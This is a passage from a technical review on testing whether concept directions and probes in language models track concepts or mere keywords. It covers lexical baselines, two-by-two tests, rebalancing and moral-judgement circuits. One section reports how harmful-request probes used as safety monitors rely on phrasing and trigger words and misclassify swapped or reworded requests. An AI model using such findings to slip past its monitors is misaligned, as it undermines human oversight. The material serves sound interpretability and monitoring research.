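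Reblitz-Richardson describes tests with held-out keywords, paraphrases and adversarial swaps but ran none of them, and reports no random-label control. Reblitz-Richardson argues that transfer across types of pair makes the held-out-keyword and adversarial tests unnecessary, and leaves paraphrases to future work. The argument is reasonable for held-out keywords in the context-dependent set, where the transfer test removed most of the changed words. It doesn't extend to the 240 single-word pairs, which were also used to build the directions for separate moral foundations. It is also weaker for adversarial swaps, because a surface feature shared by all four types of pair would also transfer.

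### What probes for harmful requests learn

The best recent evidence about these tests comes from probes that detect harmful requests to language models. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to distinguish harmful requests from ordinary ones in models from three families. The probes were more than 98 per cent accurate on held-out requests from the same collections, but a classifier that used only counts of words and short phrases usually scored above 95 per cent. On two other collections of harmful requests, the probes recognised between 0 and 43 per cent.

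Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each request while keeping its structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still classified 63 to 92 per cent of these harmless requests as harmful. Since the harmful content was gone, the probes must have depended heavily on how the requests were phrased. When GPT-4o reworded the harmless versions, the probes classified 83 to 100 per cent of them correctly. The probes also responded to trigger words. They classified as harmful 40 to 80 per cent of the harmless prompts in XSTest, a collection of questions with alarming vocabulary, such as how to kill a Python process.

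When Wang and colleagues asked the models directly whether requests were safe, the models answered correctly at least 96 per cent of the time on the four collections tested. The probes had separated the training data using something other than what the models used to answer.

In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) compared the word-only baseline with directions on harder material. Schwarz built difference-in-means directions in five models from 100 harmful and 100 ordinary requests, then tested them on 70 pairs, each with a harmful and a legitimate request on the same topic and in similar phrasing. The table gives the AUROC ranges, where 0.5 is chance.

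| Classifier, trained on broad data | Broad test | Matched pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Directions in five models | 0.996–0.999 | 0.701–0.860 |
| TF-IDF on words or on character sequences | 0.976–0.987 | 0.535–0.567 |

On the broad test, the directions scored at most about 0.02 higher than the word-only classifiers. On the matched pairs they scored 0.13 to 0.33 higher, even though their scores had dropped sharply. The directions had therefore captured something beyond vocabulary, but the broad test barely detected this. They were still poor filters because, at the threshold Schwarz had set on the broad data, they blocked 69 to 99 per cent of the legitimate requests in the pairs while catching 94 to 100 per cent of the harmful ones.

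Schwarz's directions blocked at most 1.2 per cent of the harmless XSTest prompts, far fewer than Wang and colleagues' probes did. The two studies used different layers, training data and ways of computing the direction, so the gap can't be attributed to any one of these differences. Alarming words in a harmless setting weren't enough to trigger Schwarz's directions, but a request on a dangerous topic usually was. This suggests that a direction can also rely on shortcuts other than trigger words, such as topic.

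The matched pairs have their own lexical cues. When Schwarz trained the word-based TF-IDF classifier on some of the pairs and tested it on the rest, its AUROC rose from 0.535 to 0.955. Hidden-state classifiers trained in the same way reached 0.980 to 0.995, only 0.03 to 0.04 higher. The texts were the same in both cases, so the word-only score is a meaningful floor only if the word-only classifier and the probe learn from the same training data.

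Probes that monitor a conversation token by token can also depend on keywords. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) reports that such probes often rely on a few high-scoring tokens, so they raise false alarms when technical terms from biology or chemistry appear in innocent discussions. The false alarms persisted even when the training data included many innocent discussions in the same fields.

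### Early layers and early training as warning signs

Near-perfect accuracy at the first layer is a warning sign that takes little compute to check. A hidden state there has been through only one attention block and is still close to the token's own embedding, so the words probably account for most of what a probe finds. Wang and colleagues' probes reached 94 to 98 per cent accuracy at the first layer on requests like those in training, but recognised only 23 to 33 per cent of the harmful requests in a new collection. Reblitz-Richardson also reports that moral content can be decoded from the earliest layer of OLMo-2.

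High first-layer accuracy shows that the words are enough to separate the texts, but not whether a direction from a later layer relies on them. In Hewitt and Liang's experiments, a linear probe was less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first (96.6 against 97.2 per cent), but its selectivity rose from 26.0 to 31.4, so it apparently depended less on recognising individual words. Using a later layer doesn't reliably remove this dependence, though. Wang and colleagues' middle-layer and last-layer probes still recognised only 32 to 46 per cent of the new harmful requests.

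The order in which abilities appear during training can also be a warning sign. In Reblitz-Richardson's four sets, those with higher lexical floors had earlier onsets. If the two orders were unrelated, they would match perfectly one time in 24, so the match is suggestive but not conclusive. The middle of the order is uncertain because the onset for the context-dependent pairs varied from step 4,000 to 7,000 depending on the data split, while syntax appeared at step 6,000.

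An onset defined by a fixed accuracy can mean very different things. At step 1,000, the single-word moral probe counted as having found the distinction with an accuracy of 0.760, although word counts alone reach 0.86 on those pairs. The context-dependent probe had an accuracy of 0.709 at its onset, about 8 points above its floor. Measuring transfer instead of average accuracy also changes the onset step, since transfer between the context-dependent types had already passed 0.70 by step 3,000.

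Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* that nobody has independently validated the assumption that changes in a probe's performance track what a model is learning. An early onset is a good reason to compute the lexical floor, which is still worth computing when the onset is late.

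## Varying the keyword and the concept independently

A high lexical floor shows that words alone could account for a direction's accuracy, but not how much of the direction's score comes from those words. To measure that, the builder can write texts that have the keyword without the concept, or the concept without the keyword, and check how they score on the direction.

### The two-by-two test

Most texts in a keyword contrast have both the concept and the keyword, or neither. The two-by-two test adds the two missing combinations. For a direction that should measure unfair treatment, with "unfair" as the keyword, a group of four sentences might be:

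| | With "unfair" | Without "unfair" |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair treatment | "The manager was unfair to pay Ana less than Tom for the same work" | "The manager had no reason to pay Ana less than Tom for the same work" |
| No unfair treatment | "The manager was not unfair to pay Ana as much as Tom for the same work" | "The manager agreed to pay Ana as much as Tom for the same work" |

All four sentences have the same people and topic. Both sentences in the top row also criticise the manager openly. If the one without "unfair" only reported the pay gap, it would express the concept more weakly, and the measured effect of the keyword would wrongly include that difference.

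Besides negated sentences, the builder needs other sentences that contain the keyword without the concept. Some should use the word in another sense, such as "The manager let Ana and Tom toss an unfair coin", and others should quote it, such as "The manager asked Ana and Tom how to spell 'unfair'". If "fair" is also a keyword, "The manager met Ana and Tom at the village fair" is another good test. Averaging the scores for each kind of sentence separately helps because the errors have different causes. A high score for the coin sentence suggests that the direction responds to the word in any sense. If only the negated sentences score high, the direction probably distinguishes senses but ignores "not".

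Whether a sentence lacks the concept depends on what the direction is meant to measure. If it is meant to measure whether a text discusses fairness at all, the negated sentence also contains the concept, and only sentences like those about the coin, the spelling and the village fair contain the keyword without the concept.

Suppose the direction gives the four groups these average projections (the numbers are invented):

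| | Keyword present | Keyword absent |
|---|---|---|
| Concept present | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| Concept absent | 1.5 | 0.2 |

The concept effect is the average change in score when the concept is added and the keyword stays the same. The keyword effect is the reverse:

$$E_{\text{concept}} = \frac{(2.0-1.5)+(0.8-0.2)}{2} = 0.55$$

$$E_{\text{keyword}} = \frac{(2.0-0.8)+(1.5-0.2)}{2} = 1.25$$

The original contrast set compares only the groups that score 2.0 and 0.2, a difference of 1.8. The keyword and concept effects always add up to this difference, because the scores of the two new groups cancel out. Here the keyword accounts for 1.25 of the 1.8, or 69 per cent.

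Someone building the direction from only the original texts might set the threshold for unfair treatment at 1.1, halfway between the two sides' averages. If every text scored close to its group's average, the direction would classify all the original texts correctly and all the new ones incorrectly.

The builder should report all four averages, because the two effects can hide an interaction between the concept and the keyword. Suppose the scores were 2.0 for both, 0.3 for the concept alone, 0.3 for the keyword alone and 0.2 for neither. The direction would respond strongly only when the word "unfair" describes unfair treatment, so it would rarely raise false alarms but would miss nearly all unfair treatment described in other words. The two effects would not reveal this, because both would be 0.9, the same as if the concept and the keyword each added 0.9 to the score independently.

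Each group of four sentences gives its own estimate of the two effects, so the spread across groups shows how precise the averages are. If the concept effect has a standard deviation of 1.0 across groups, ten groups give a standard error of 0.32 and 50 give 0.14. An average effect of 0.55 would be hard to distinguish from zero with ten groups but clear with 50.

### Partial tests on probes for harmful requests

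Researchers have tried some of these combinations on probes for harmful requests. Wang and colleagues, for example, used harmless prompts with alarming words, which have the keyword without the concept. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), other probes wrongly flagged 29 to 42 per cent of harmless prompts that sound harmful. Those probes clearly beat word-based classifiers on prompts designed to defeat keyword matching, but they lost much of that advantage on an independent set of prompts. A builder who writes all the test sentences may therefore overestimate the concept effect.

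In *The Illusion of Intent*, deleting the most predictive words had a more extreme effect, lowering the probes' AUROC from 1.0 to below 0.10. This shows a strong dependence on vocabulary, but it isn't a clean measure of the keyword effect. A probe that had only lost its information would score about 0.5, so something in the edited texts was still affecting the scores, in the wrong direction. Rewriting a sentence without the keyword is safer than deleting the word, since deletion can leave unnatural text that differs from the original in other ways.

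In *Structured but Silent*, probes for capability requirements beat word counts on requests with misleading cues. They also beat a classifier that used sentence embeddings, which represent the whole sentence as one vector, by more than 20 percentage points. Hidden states can thus contain information about a concept that is not easy to recover from the words or from a general-purpose embedding of the sentence.

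### Features that followed the word "morally"

Liga and colleagues varied moral content and a moral word independently, though they tested sparse autoencoder features rather than a single concept direction. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to approximate each hidden state as a weighted sum of a few vectors from a large set. Each vector is a feature, and its weight for a given text is its activation. Training uses no concept labels, so researchers usually find the features for a concept by contrasting texts with and without it. If a keyword appears in only one set of texts, researchers may select features that respond to the keyword.

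The first search compared moral pairs ending in "is morally" with neutral pairs, most of which ended in "is typically". In each of 14 autoencoders, trained on seven models, it found between 37 and 222 features that reacted more strongly to the edit in a moral pair than in a neutral pair. Far fewer features distinguished moral pairs from pairs about prudence, manners, taste or evidence, which also ended in "is morally". On their own, these results would suggest that most of the features represented judgements of conduct in general.

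Liga and colleagues then swapped the last words of the prompts given to Llama-3.2-1B, so that the neutral prompts ended in "morally" and the moral ones ended in "typically". The table gives the mean activation of the 91 features from one autoencoder.

| | Ending in "morally" | Ending in "typically" or similar |
|---|---|---|
| Moral content | 0.150 | 0.007 |
| Neutral content | 0.096 | 0.001 |

With the formulas above, the content effect is 0.030 and the word effect is 0.119, so the word accounts for about 80 per cent of the original difference. Content made a difference mainly when "morally" was present. The moral and non-moral judgements had activated the same features largely because they shared an ending.

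This exchange used one model and the group's earlier, less carefully matched pairs. The main experiment applied the same idea to all 14 autoencoders, using the 227 pairs that five annotators had validated. Liga and colleagues decided in advance that the features would count as following the word if descriptive phrases ending in "morally" activated them more than half as much as moral phrases did. The descriptive phrases activated them 70 to 99 per cent as much. "The harvest after a season of steady rain is morally" activated the features nearly as much as a phrase about cruelty or theft. Moral phrases without the word activated them 1 to 33 per cent as much as moral phrases with it.

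Liga and colleagues measured activation at the last token, which is "morally" in one version and "is" in the other. A feature that identifies the current token would produce this pattern, so the word is unusually likely to dominate in this experiment. A direction built by averaging over all the tokens of a long text might depend less on that word. To find out what the features responded to, Liga and colleagues changed the wording and position of the cue word, which names the kind of judgement in the fixed part of the prompt.

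| Prompt | Activation relative to "is morally" | Autoencoders in which moral pairs stand apart |
|---|---|---|
| "[phrase] is morally" | 1.00 | 12 of 14 |
| "[phrase] is ethically" | 0.79 | 7 of 14 |
| "[phrase] is socially" | 0.50 | 2 of 14 |
| "[phrase] is logically" | 0.31 | 0 of 14 |
| "Morally speaking, [phrase] is" | 0.18 | 9 of 14 |
| "[phrase] is" | 0.16 | 3 of 14 |

The middle column gives the median activation of the original features on moral phrases, in the ten autoencoders from layer 7 onwards. The features respond to more than one word, since "ethically" activated them about four-fifths as much as "morally". "Socially" and "logically" activated them less. With "Morally speaking" at the start, the features were hardly more active than with no cue. The phrase makes it just as clear that the question is moral, so the features seem to represent a type of word at the position where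 it occurs.

The last column comes from a new search for features that distinguish the moral pairs from the pairs about other standards. Any two groups of texts differ in some features, so Liga and colleagues also counted the features that distinguished two of the other standards from the remaining two. Moral pairs "stand apart" if they differ from the other pairs in more features than the two groups did in any of these comparisons. They often stood apart with a moral cue, even one at the start of the sentence, and rarely without one.

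The cue may make the model represent the moral content more distinctly, or it may fit the moral phrases better. The result for "socially" somewhat supports the second explanation. With that cue, the etiquette pairs stood apart in 5 of the 14 autoencoders, compared with none for "morally", "logically" or no cue.

### Features that preferred moral content

Some evidence points to the concept rather than its vocabulary. Liga and colleagues also selected a smaller set of features from each autoencoder by comparing moral pairs with pairs about other standards. Both sides of that comparison ended in "is morally", so the word could not separate them. On the validated pairs, these features responded more strongly to moral content in 11 of the 14 autoencoders. Descriptive phrases activated them only 9 to 40 per cent as much as moral phrases, although both ended in "morally". The same autoencoders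 therefore contain some features that mostly follow the word and others that mostly follow the content, and which ones a researcher finds depends on the comparison texts.

Some features also affected the models' judgements when the prompt contained no moral word. Liga and colleagues selected features that distinguished moral pairs from other pairs in one half of the data, then removed them while the model processed the other half. In 4 of 10 autoencoders, this reduced the model's preference for the better version of a moral pair by 5 to 10 per cent and affected the other pairs less. A feature that responded only to the word "morally" could not have produced this small effect.

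The autoencoders also miss most of what differs between the two versions of a pair. Let $d$ be the difference between the hidden states of the two versions and $\hat d$ the difference between the autoencoder's approximations of them. Liga and colleagues measured how much of the difference the autoencoder captures as

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\lVert d-\hat d\rVert^2}{\lVert d\rVert^2}$$

A perfect approximation scores 1, and an autoencoder that treated the two versions as identical would score 0. With "morally" in the prompt, the average score was below 0 for 13 of the 14 autoencoders and 0.38 for the other. Without it, the averages ranged from 0.10 to 0.49. An autoencoder learns to approximate whole hidden states, and changing "comforting" to "mocking" several words earlier alters only a small part of the state at the last token. The results therefore show what researchers may select if they rely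 on these features, but a direction computed directly from the hidden states could still contain moral information that the features omit.

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, found that features outside the moral domain show a similar dependence on words. They selected features that were more active on step-by-step reasoning than on other text, then inserted a few of the words associated with each feature into text without reasoning. This activated 45 to 90 per cent of the features, depending on the model, layer and dataset. For the rest, they had a language model look for text without reasoning that activated the feature and for paraphrases of reasoning that did not. None of the features they tested this way met their criteria for representing reasoning. A deliberate search for counterexamples can show that a feature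 can fail, but not how often it fails on ordinary text. The two-by-two averages are more informative about how often that happens.

### Balancing the texts

If the keyword effect is large, the most direct fix is to add the missing combinations to the contrast set and recompute the direction. For example, if each side has 40 texts, with the keyword in every positive text and no negative one, the builder can add 20 positive texts without the keyword and 20 negative texts with it. The keyword then appears in 67 per cent of positive texts and 33 per cent of negative ones. In the earlier algebra, where the keyword's part of the hidden state was twice as long as the concept's and at right angles to it, this raises the direction's cosine with the concept from 0.45 to 0.83.

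The builder doesn't need equal numbers of texts to remove the rest of the imbalance. Let $m_{CK}$ be the average hidden state of the texts with both concept and keyword, $m_C$ and $m_K$ the averages for the concept alone and the keyword alone, and $m_0$ the average for neither. The balanced direction is

$$d = \frac{(m_{CK}-m_K)+(m_C-m_0)}{2}$$

The keyword is the same on both sides of each subtraction, so its average contribution cancels. But the small groups count as much as the large ones, so 20 unusual sentences can add considerable noise. They can also introduce a new confound. For example, if all the added negative texts are about village fairs, the direction may represent the absence of stalls and livestock. Mixing negations, quotations and other senses of the word makes this less likely.

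Liga and colleagues found good evidence for this approach when they selected features with "morally" on both sides of the comparison. Matching the two sides more closely, with the same selection method and autoencoders as before, was enough to find features that mostly responded more strongly to moral content.

### Extracting the direction again without the keywords

The builder can also remove the keywords from both sides and see whether the direction changes. *From Stories to Features* describes such a test on directions built from pairs of stories that a language model wrote, one expressing a concept and the other its opposite. The two stories in each pair shared a premise and characters, but their vocabulary still differed. "Sorry" appeared in 39 of 200 English stories about admitting an error and in none of the 200 about hiding one. Across 1,036 concepts, a classifier based on words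 and word pairs separated the two sides with a median AUROC of 0.986.

For ten concepts, the researchers replaced the 30 most distinctive words of each side with neutral nouns such as "place" and "thing", and extracted the directions again from Qwen3-8B. For eight of the concepts, the new direction had a cosine of 0.94 to 0.98 with the original. The cosine was 0.91 for "universalism" and 0.78 for "utilitarian push". Replacing 60 other words left the cosine at 0.98 or higher for every concept, so the larger changes came from removing the distinctive words.

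The researchers conclude that most of the directions capture the concept and not only its characteristic words. The result makes it unlikely that these directions depend on a few keywords, but the stories contain many other words that could separate the two sides, including synonyms of the masked ones, and a model can often infer a missing word from its context. A stronger test would compute the lexical floor on the masked stories and keep masking words until the floor was near chance. A cosine of 0.94 also allows for more change than it may suggest, because the component of the new direction perpendicular to the original is about a third of the new direction's length.

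Across the ten concepts, the lexical floor also doesn't predict how much a direction depends on its keywords. Words separated the stories about legalism almost perfectly, yet masking left that direction at 0.94. Words separated the stories about utilitarian push slightly less well, but masking changed that direction the most.

Masking suits long texts, in which 60 words are a small part of the vocabulary. Replacing the verbs in "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman" with the same neutral word would make the sentences identical. The builder has to paraphrase instead, for example by contrasting "She told the woman's secret to her rivals" with "She told the woman's address to her driver". Each paraphrase adds new differences in wording, so it helps to use many paraphrases.

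### Subtracting a keyword direction

Subtraction changes the direction and leaves the contrast set as it is. The builder estimates a vector $k$ for the keyword, scales it to length 1 and removes the part of the concept direction that lies along it:

$$d' = d - (d\cdot k)\,k$$

Xu (2026), in *From Geometry to Behavior*, studied a direction that makes models explain things by analogy. The direction came from prompts that asked for an analogy and prompts that asked for a technical explanation. At high steering strength, it made the models repeat the word "imagine". Xu subtracted from the direction the vectors that raise the probability of "imagine" and related words. At a strength of 2, this reduced occurrences of "imagine" by 92 per cent in a Gemma model and 75 per cent in a Llama model. At the normal strengths of 0.5 to 1, the original and cleaned directions performed about equally well. At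 strengths of 3 and above, the cleaned direction could still make the model repeat other words, such as "okay" and "picture".

The subtraction shortened the direction by only 1 to 5 per cent, which Xu interprets as evidence that the direction mainly represents meaning. But the change in length understates how much was removed. If the removed part is a fraction $f$ of the original length, the remaining length is $\sqrt{1-f^2}$, so a 5 per cent reduction means that $f$ was about 0.31. Xu also subtracted vectors for writing certain words, which may differ from the vectors that represent having read them. The prompts on one side all asked for an analogy, so the direction could still encode that request.

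The main risk of subtraction is removing part of the concept. A model learns what "unfair" means largely from texts about unfair treatment, so the keyword's vector is likely to overlap with the concept's. In the earlier notation, the original direction is $u + w$, where $u$ is the concept's part and $w$ is the keyword's. If the cosine between $u$ and $w$ is $c$, subtracting everything along $w$ leaves only the part of $u$ perpendicular to $w$, which is $\sqrt{1-c^2}$ times as long as $u$. The table shows the result when $w$ is twice as long as $u$.

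| Cosine between $u$ and $w$ | Original direction's cosine with the concept | Cosine after subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| 0.8 | 0.91 | 0.60 |

If the concept and keyword vectors are at right angles, subtraction recovers the concept vector $u$ exactly. If their cosine is above about 0.6, subtraction moves the direction further from the concept. Balancing the texts also gives $u$, but at a cosine of 0.5 the balanced direction's score rises as much for the keyword alone as for the concept alone, because the keyword vector points partly towards the concept. Subtraction removes the response to the keyword but reduces the concept's contribution by a quarter. Someone who needs few false alarms might accept that loss, but someone studying how the model represents fairness probably should not.

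A poor estimate of the keyword vector makes the loss worse. If the builder estimates it by comparing ordinary texts that contain "unfair" with texts that don't, most of the first group will also describe unfair treatment, and the vector will include much of the concept. The two-by-two texts give a better estimate, because the builder can hold the concept fixed and compare texts with and without the keyword.

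Another experiment by Liga and colleagues suggests that this overlap exists for moral words. In eight models, they estimated the direction that leads the later layers towards words such as "morality" and "ethics", without using their moral pairs. They then removed it from the hidden state, or replaced it with the direction of another standard, in prompts that didn't contain "morally". In seven of the models, the preference for the better version of a moral pair fell by 2 to 11 per cent, while the preference on other pairs fell less or not at all. A direction defined by moral vocabulary therefore carries some information that the models use in moral judgement, so subtracting it to remove the vocabulary would also remove that information.

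### Filtering with sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder offers a way to change many small parts of a direction at once. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, score each feature by how well it separates the two sides of the contrast set:

$$s = \frac{|\bar a_P-\bar a_N|}{\sigma_P^2+\sigma_N^2}$$

Here $\bar a_P$ and $\bar a_N$ are the feature's average activations on the two sides, and $\sigma_P^2$ and $\sigma_N^2$ are its variances. The method multiplies the activations of the highest-scoring features by 10 to 100, converts the result back into hidden states, and computes the direction from those states.

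In Llama-3.1-8B, this raised the success rate of steering for all six concepts tested, by 2 to 16 percentage points. For political speech, the success rate of steering with the difference in means rose from 20 to 36 per cent. Each figure comes from 50 prompts, so a gain of 2 points is one more successful response. Zhao and colleagues also tried many combinations of how many features to amplify and by how much, which gave the filtered directions more chances to do well. Still, amplifying features outside the selected set usually reduced success, so the selection probably identifies features that matter for steering.

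The filter removes noise, which is a different problem from confounding. If "unfair" appears in every positive text and no negative one, a feature that detects the word has a large difference between the two sets and little variance within each. Suppose its averages differ by 1 and its variance is 0.05 in each set, so it scores 10. A feature that responds to unfair treatment in any wording might also differ by 1 but have a variance of 0.5 in each set, and score 1. The filter would then amplify the keyword's feature and leave the concept's feature unchanged. Zhao and colleagues did not test keywords separately.

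Sparse autoencoders may favour keywords even before the filter selects any features. Ma and colleagues analyse a simplified case in which a cue word always uses the same dimension while the behaviour varies over many. An autoencoder's sparsity penalty sets small activations to zero and shrinks the rest. Suppose the cue and the behaviour each contribute a vector of length 1, but the behaviour's vector is spread over 100 dimensions, with a typical size of 0.1 in each. If the penalty removes 0.3 from every activation, the cue keeps 0.7 and nearly all of the behaviour's vector disappears. By their formula, less than 0.3 per cent of its squared length survives on average. Real autoencoders are more complicated, and Ma and colleagues use the model to motivate their tests, but it shows how a feature for "unfair" could survive when the signal from the many forms of unfair treatment does not.

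Filtering is more promising if the builder uses the two-by-two texts to choose features, keeping those that are active for the concept without the keyword and inactive for the keyword without the concept. The low capture rates that Liga and colleagues found would still limit this filtering. Zhao and colleagues add back, unchanged, the part of the hidden state that the autoencoder failed to approximate, so any keyword information in that part remains in the direction.

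After any of these repairs, the builder should repeat the two-by-two test with new sentences and at least some new keywords, because a direction repaired with texts about "unfair" may still respond strongly to "unjust" or "biased".

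## Testing the direction against other concepts that fit the same pairs

A direction can pass the vocabulary tests and still measure something other than the moral concept. "She sold the woman's secrets to her rivals" contains no accusing word, but it describes an unpleasant event, a broken norm and a conflict between people, and it resembles a line from a news story. A high score could reflect any of these features. Each is a rival interpretation of the score, like academic aspiration in Cronbach and Meehl's example. A builder can test each rival with texts that should score differently depending on whether the direction measures that feature or the moral concept.

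### Comparison sets for four rivals

The table lists comparison texts for a direction meant to separate good conduct from bad. The first three come from Liga and colleagues, and the last is invented.

| Rival | Comparison texts | What a strong response suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Valence | Winning or losing a raffle at a village fair | The direction tracks how pleasant events are |
| Other norms | Trimming or hacking the hedges of a historic mansion | It tracks good and bad performance by any standard |
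| Topic | A pair about your own seatbelt, matched with one about your child's | It tracks the situation, whoever is at risk |
| Register | The same theft told as a court record and as gossip | It tracks the style of writing |

Testing a moral relevance direction for valence, when it was built from contrasts such as "betrayed" against "greeted", requires pairs that set an unpleasant event against a neutral one. The builder could compare "The flu exhausted the woman" with "The tram carried the woman", since neither sentence describes a morally relevant act.

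For the first three rivals, let $\Delta_M$ be the average difference in score between the two versions of the moral pairs, and $\Delta_R$ the same difference for the rival's pairs. Their ratio is

$$r = \frac{\Delta_R}{\Delta_M}$$

The ratio is near 0 for a direction that does not respond to the rival and near 1 for one that responds to it as strongly as to the moral pairs. The ratio is hard to interpret if the difference in pleasantness is larger in one set of pairs than in the other. For example, if readers rate the versions of the moral pairs 2.4 points apart in pleasantness and those of the raffle pairs 1.2 points apart, a direction that measured only pleasantness would have a ratio of 0.5, which could be mistaken for partial specificity. The builder therefore needs readers' ratings of both sets.

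Register differs in that only the style changes, not the content. Reblitz-Richardson took probes trained on short statements and tested them on longer, story-like texts about dilemmas between two foundations. The probes' directions scored the dilemma above its neutral partner in more than 90 per cent of pairs. But with the thresholds learned from the short statements, the loyalty and authority probes classified the new texts barely better than chance, because the scores as a whole had shifted with the style. A direction with this fault can still rank two sermons, but comparing a sermon's score with a tweet's would partly measure the difference in genre.

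### The attention heads behind a moral answer

Liga and colleagues ran the most extensive comparison of moral judgement with other kinds of judgement, on 14 Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Their main experiment was on attention heads, the parts of an attention block that each bring in information from earlier tokens.

For each pair, they ran the model on the worse phrase but copied in one head's output from the better phrase, then recorded how far the answer moved. They measured the answer as the total probability of 14 positive next words, such as "acceptable", minus that of 14 negative ones, such as "wrong". If $e_h$ is the change caused by head $h$, its share of the effect on that pair is

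$$\text{share}_h = \frac{|e_h|}{\sum_{h'}|e_{h'}|}$$

Without this division, almost every head would have seemed to respond to moral content. On the group's early materials, 86 to 100 per cent of the heads in each base model had a larger raw effect on moral pairs than on descriptive ones. In Llama-3.2-1B, the average effect on moral pairs was 2.25 times the effect on descriptive pairs, but only 1.03 times the effect on pairs that used the same prompt but concerned other norms. The large difference between moral and descriptive pairs therefore did not come from moral content.

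In each model, Liga and colleagues chose the ten heads whose effects on the early moral pairs most exceeded their effects on the descriptive ones. They then tested these heads on the 227 pairs that annotators had validated, and divided the heads' share on moral pairs by their share on pairs about prudence, etiquette, aesthetics and reasoning. Averaged over the 14 models, the ratio was 1.00 when the prompt contained "morally" (97.5 per cent interval 0.92 to 1.07) and 0.90 when it didn't (0.84 to 0.96). Both intervals fall between 0.8 and 1.25, the range the researchers had set in advance to mean no meaningful preference for moral content. The ratios were almost the same, 0.99 and 0.90, when they compared only pairs that annotators considered equally far apart.

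The models also depended on these heads for both kinds of judgement. With "morally" in the prompt, when Liga and colleagues replaced the heads' outputs with their averages, the preference for the better phrase fell by a median of 23 per cent on moral pairs and 28 per cent on the other norms. Without the word, the median falls were 18 and 21 per cent. Replacing ten random heads reduced the preference by about 1 per cent. On 400 scenarios the group had not written, taken from the ETHICS benchmark of everyday moral judgements, removing the heads reduced the difference between acceptable and unacceptable conduct by 37 to 39 per cent.

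The presence of a person also affects the heads' share, so these results may not show a response to the breaking of norms. In the first comparison with descriptive pairs, the share was about a fifth larger for the non-moral norms than for pairs about things, such as a harvest after rain or drought, but the descriptive pairs contained no people. Liga and colleagues therefore wrote pairs in which something good or bad happens to a person and nobody's conduct is judged, such as the raffle pair, and kept the 58 that three language models approved. Without "morally" in the prompt, the heads had the same share on these pairs as on the non-moral norms. The extra fifth, which could have been mistaken for evidence of a circuit that judges conduct, had come from the presence of a person. With "morally" in the prompt, the share for the pairs about people fell halfway between those for the other two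 groups, so part of the difference may still depend on conduct.

### A direction shared by every kind of judgement

Liga and colleagues also computed good-minus-bad directions by subtracting the mean last-token activation of the bad examples from that of the good ones. Three quarters of the way through the layers, the direction from moral pairs had a cosine of 0.72 to 0.94 with the direction from the other norms, depending on the model. Its cosine with the direction from descriptive pairs was nearly as high, at 0.62 to 0.88. Unrelated vectors in so many dimensions would have cosines near 0.

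A simple model shows how much overlap this means. Suppose each direction is a shared part $e$ plus a part of its own, $m$ for moral pairs and $n$ for the other norms. If the three parts are at right angles to one another, and $m$ and $n$ are equally long, the cosine is

$$\cos(e+m,\;e+n) = \frac{\lVert e\rVert^2}{\lVert e\rVert^2+\lVert m\rVert^2}$$

The cosine then equals the fraction of each direction's squared length that comes from the shared part, so only 6 to 28 per cent would be specific to the moral pairs. The true share may be lower, because noise in the two estimates also lowers the cosine.

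In all 14 models, adding a good-minus-bad direction to the hidden state made the evaluation of both versions of a pair more favourable. One step typically raised it by 70 to 150 per cent of the difference in evaluation between the two versions, for moral, non-moral and descriptive pairs alike. According to the paper's main text, the direction came from pairs about non-moral norms, but according to its appendix, the moral pairs contributed too. The effect on moral pairs is more surprising if the main text is right. Neither account includes descriptive pairs among the sources, yet the direction changed judgements about harvests and strawberries as readily as judgements about cruelty.

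The difference in means between examples of good and bad conduct is probably a direction for good and bad in general. Balancing keywords would not prevent this, because one side would still describe good things and the other bad things.

### Evidence that models also represent the moral category

Models can tell a moral matter from a rude or careless one. Liga and colleagues gave them phrases followed by "is a matter of" and compared the probabilities of words for different standards, such as "morality", "safety", "manners", "taste" and "evidence". After five example sentences, the models gave the annotators' chosen standard the highest probability in 81 to 92 per cent of prompts, depending on the model. Without the examples, the figure was 54 to 76 per cent. Guessing would give 20 per cent. The test used only pairs whose standard at least four of the five annotators had confirmed, so the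 results cover only clear cases.

The moral phrases in that test differ from the others in topic, so a model could do well by associating theft or cruelty with "morality". The twins make this explanation less likely because in most of them the moral and non-moral members differ only in who bears the consequence, such as your child or yourself. Liga and colleagues trained a classifier on the hidden state to separate the moral pairs from the other norms, then applied it to the twins without retraining. The classifier gave the moral member the higher moral score in 90 per cent of the twins with "morally" in the prompt and 91 per cent without it, where guessing would give 50 per cent.

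A classifier could still learn to tell the twins apart by whether they mention another person, since a phrase about harming your child does and its twin usually doesn't. A builder could test this with phrases that mention someone who is not at risk, such as "driving your child to school without fastening your own seatbelt". If such a phrase gets a high moral score, the classifier is probably responding to the mention of the child.

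The distinction between morality and convention seems weaker in ordinary writing. Yu and colleagues built directions for moral foundations from vignettes and applied them to Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation. In seven base models, every foundation's posts separated from a social-norm baseline at the best layer, by 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations. At the lower end, the two groups' scores overlap almost completely.

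The category also has only a small influence on the verdict. When Liga and colleagues removed or exchanged the direction for words such as "morality", the preference on moral pairs fell by 2 to 11 per cent in seven of eight models. On descriptive pairs it fell by at most 2 per cent, so information about the category does seem to affect moral judgement in particular. But with one exception, the fall was specific to moral pairs only when the prompt did not contain "morally". It was also much smaller than the typical effect of removing the ten shared heads.

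A probe can also find the category in parts of a model where it makes little difference. A classifier using the output of those ten heads identified which of the five standards applied with a median accuracy of 83 per cent, yet the heads accounted for about the same share of the effect for every standard. Ten random heads also gave 83 per cent. High accuracy shows that the information is available, but not that the model uses it there.

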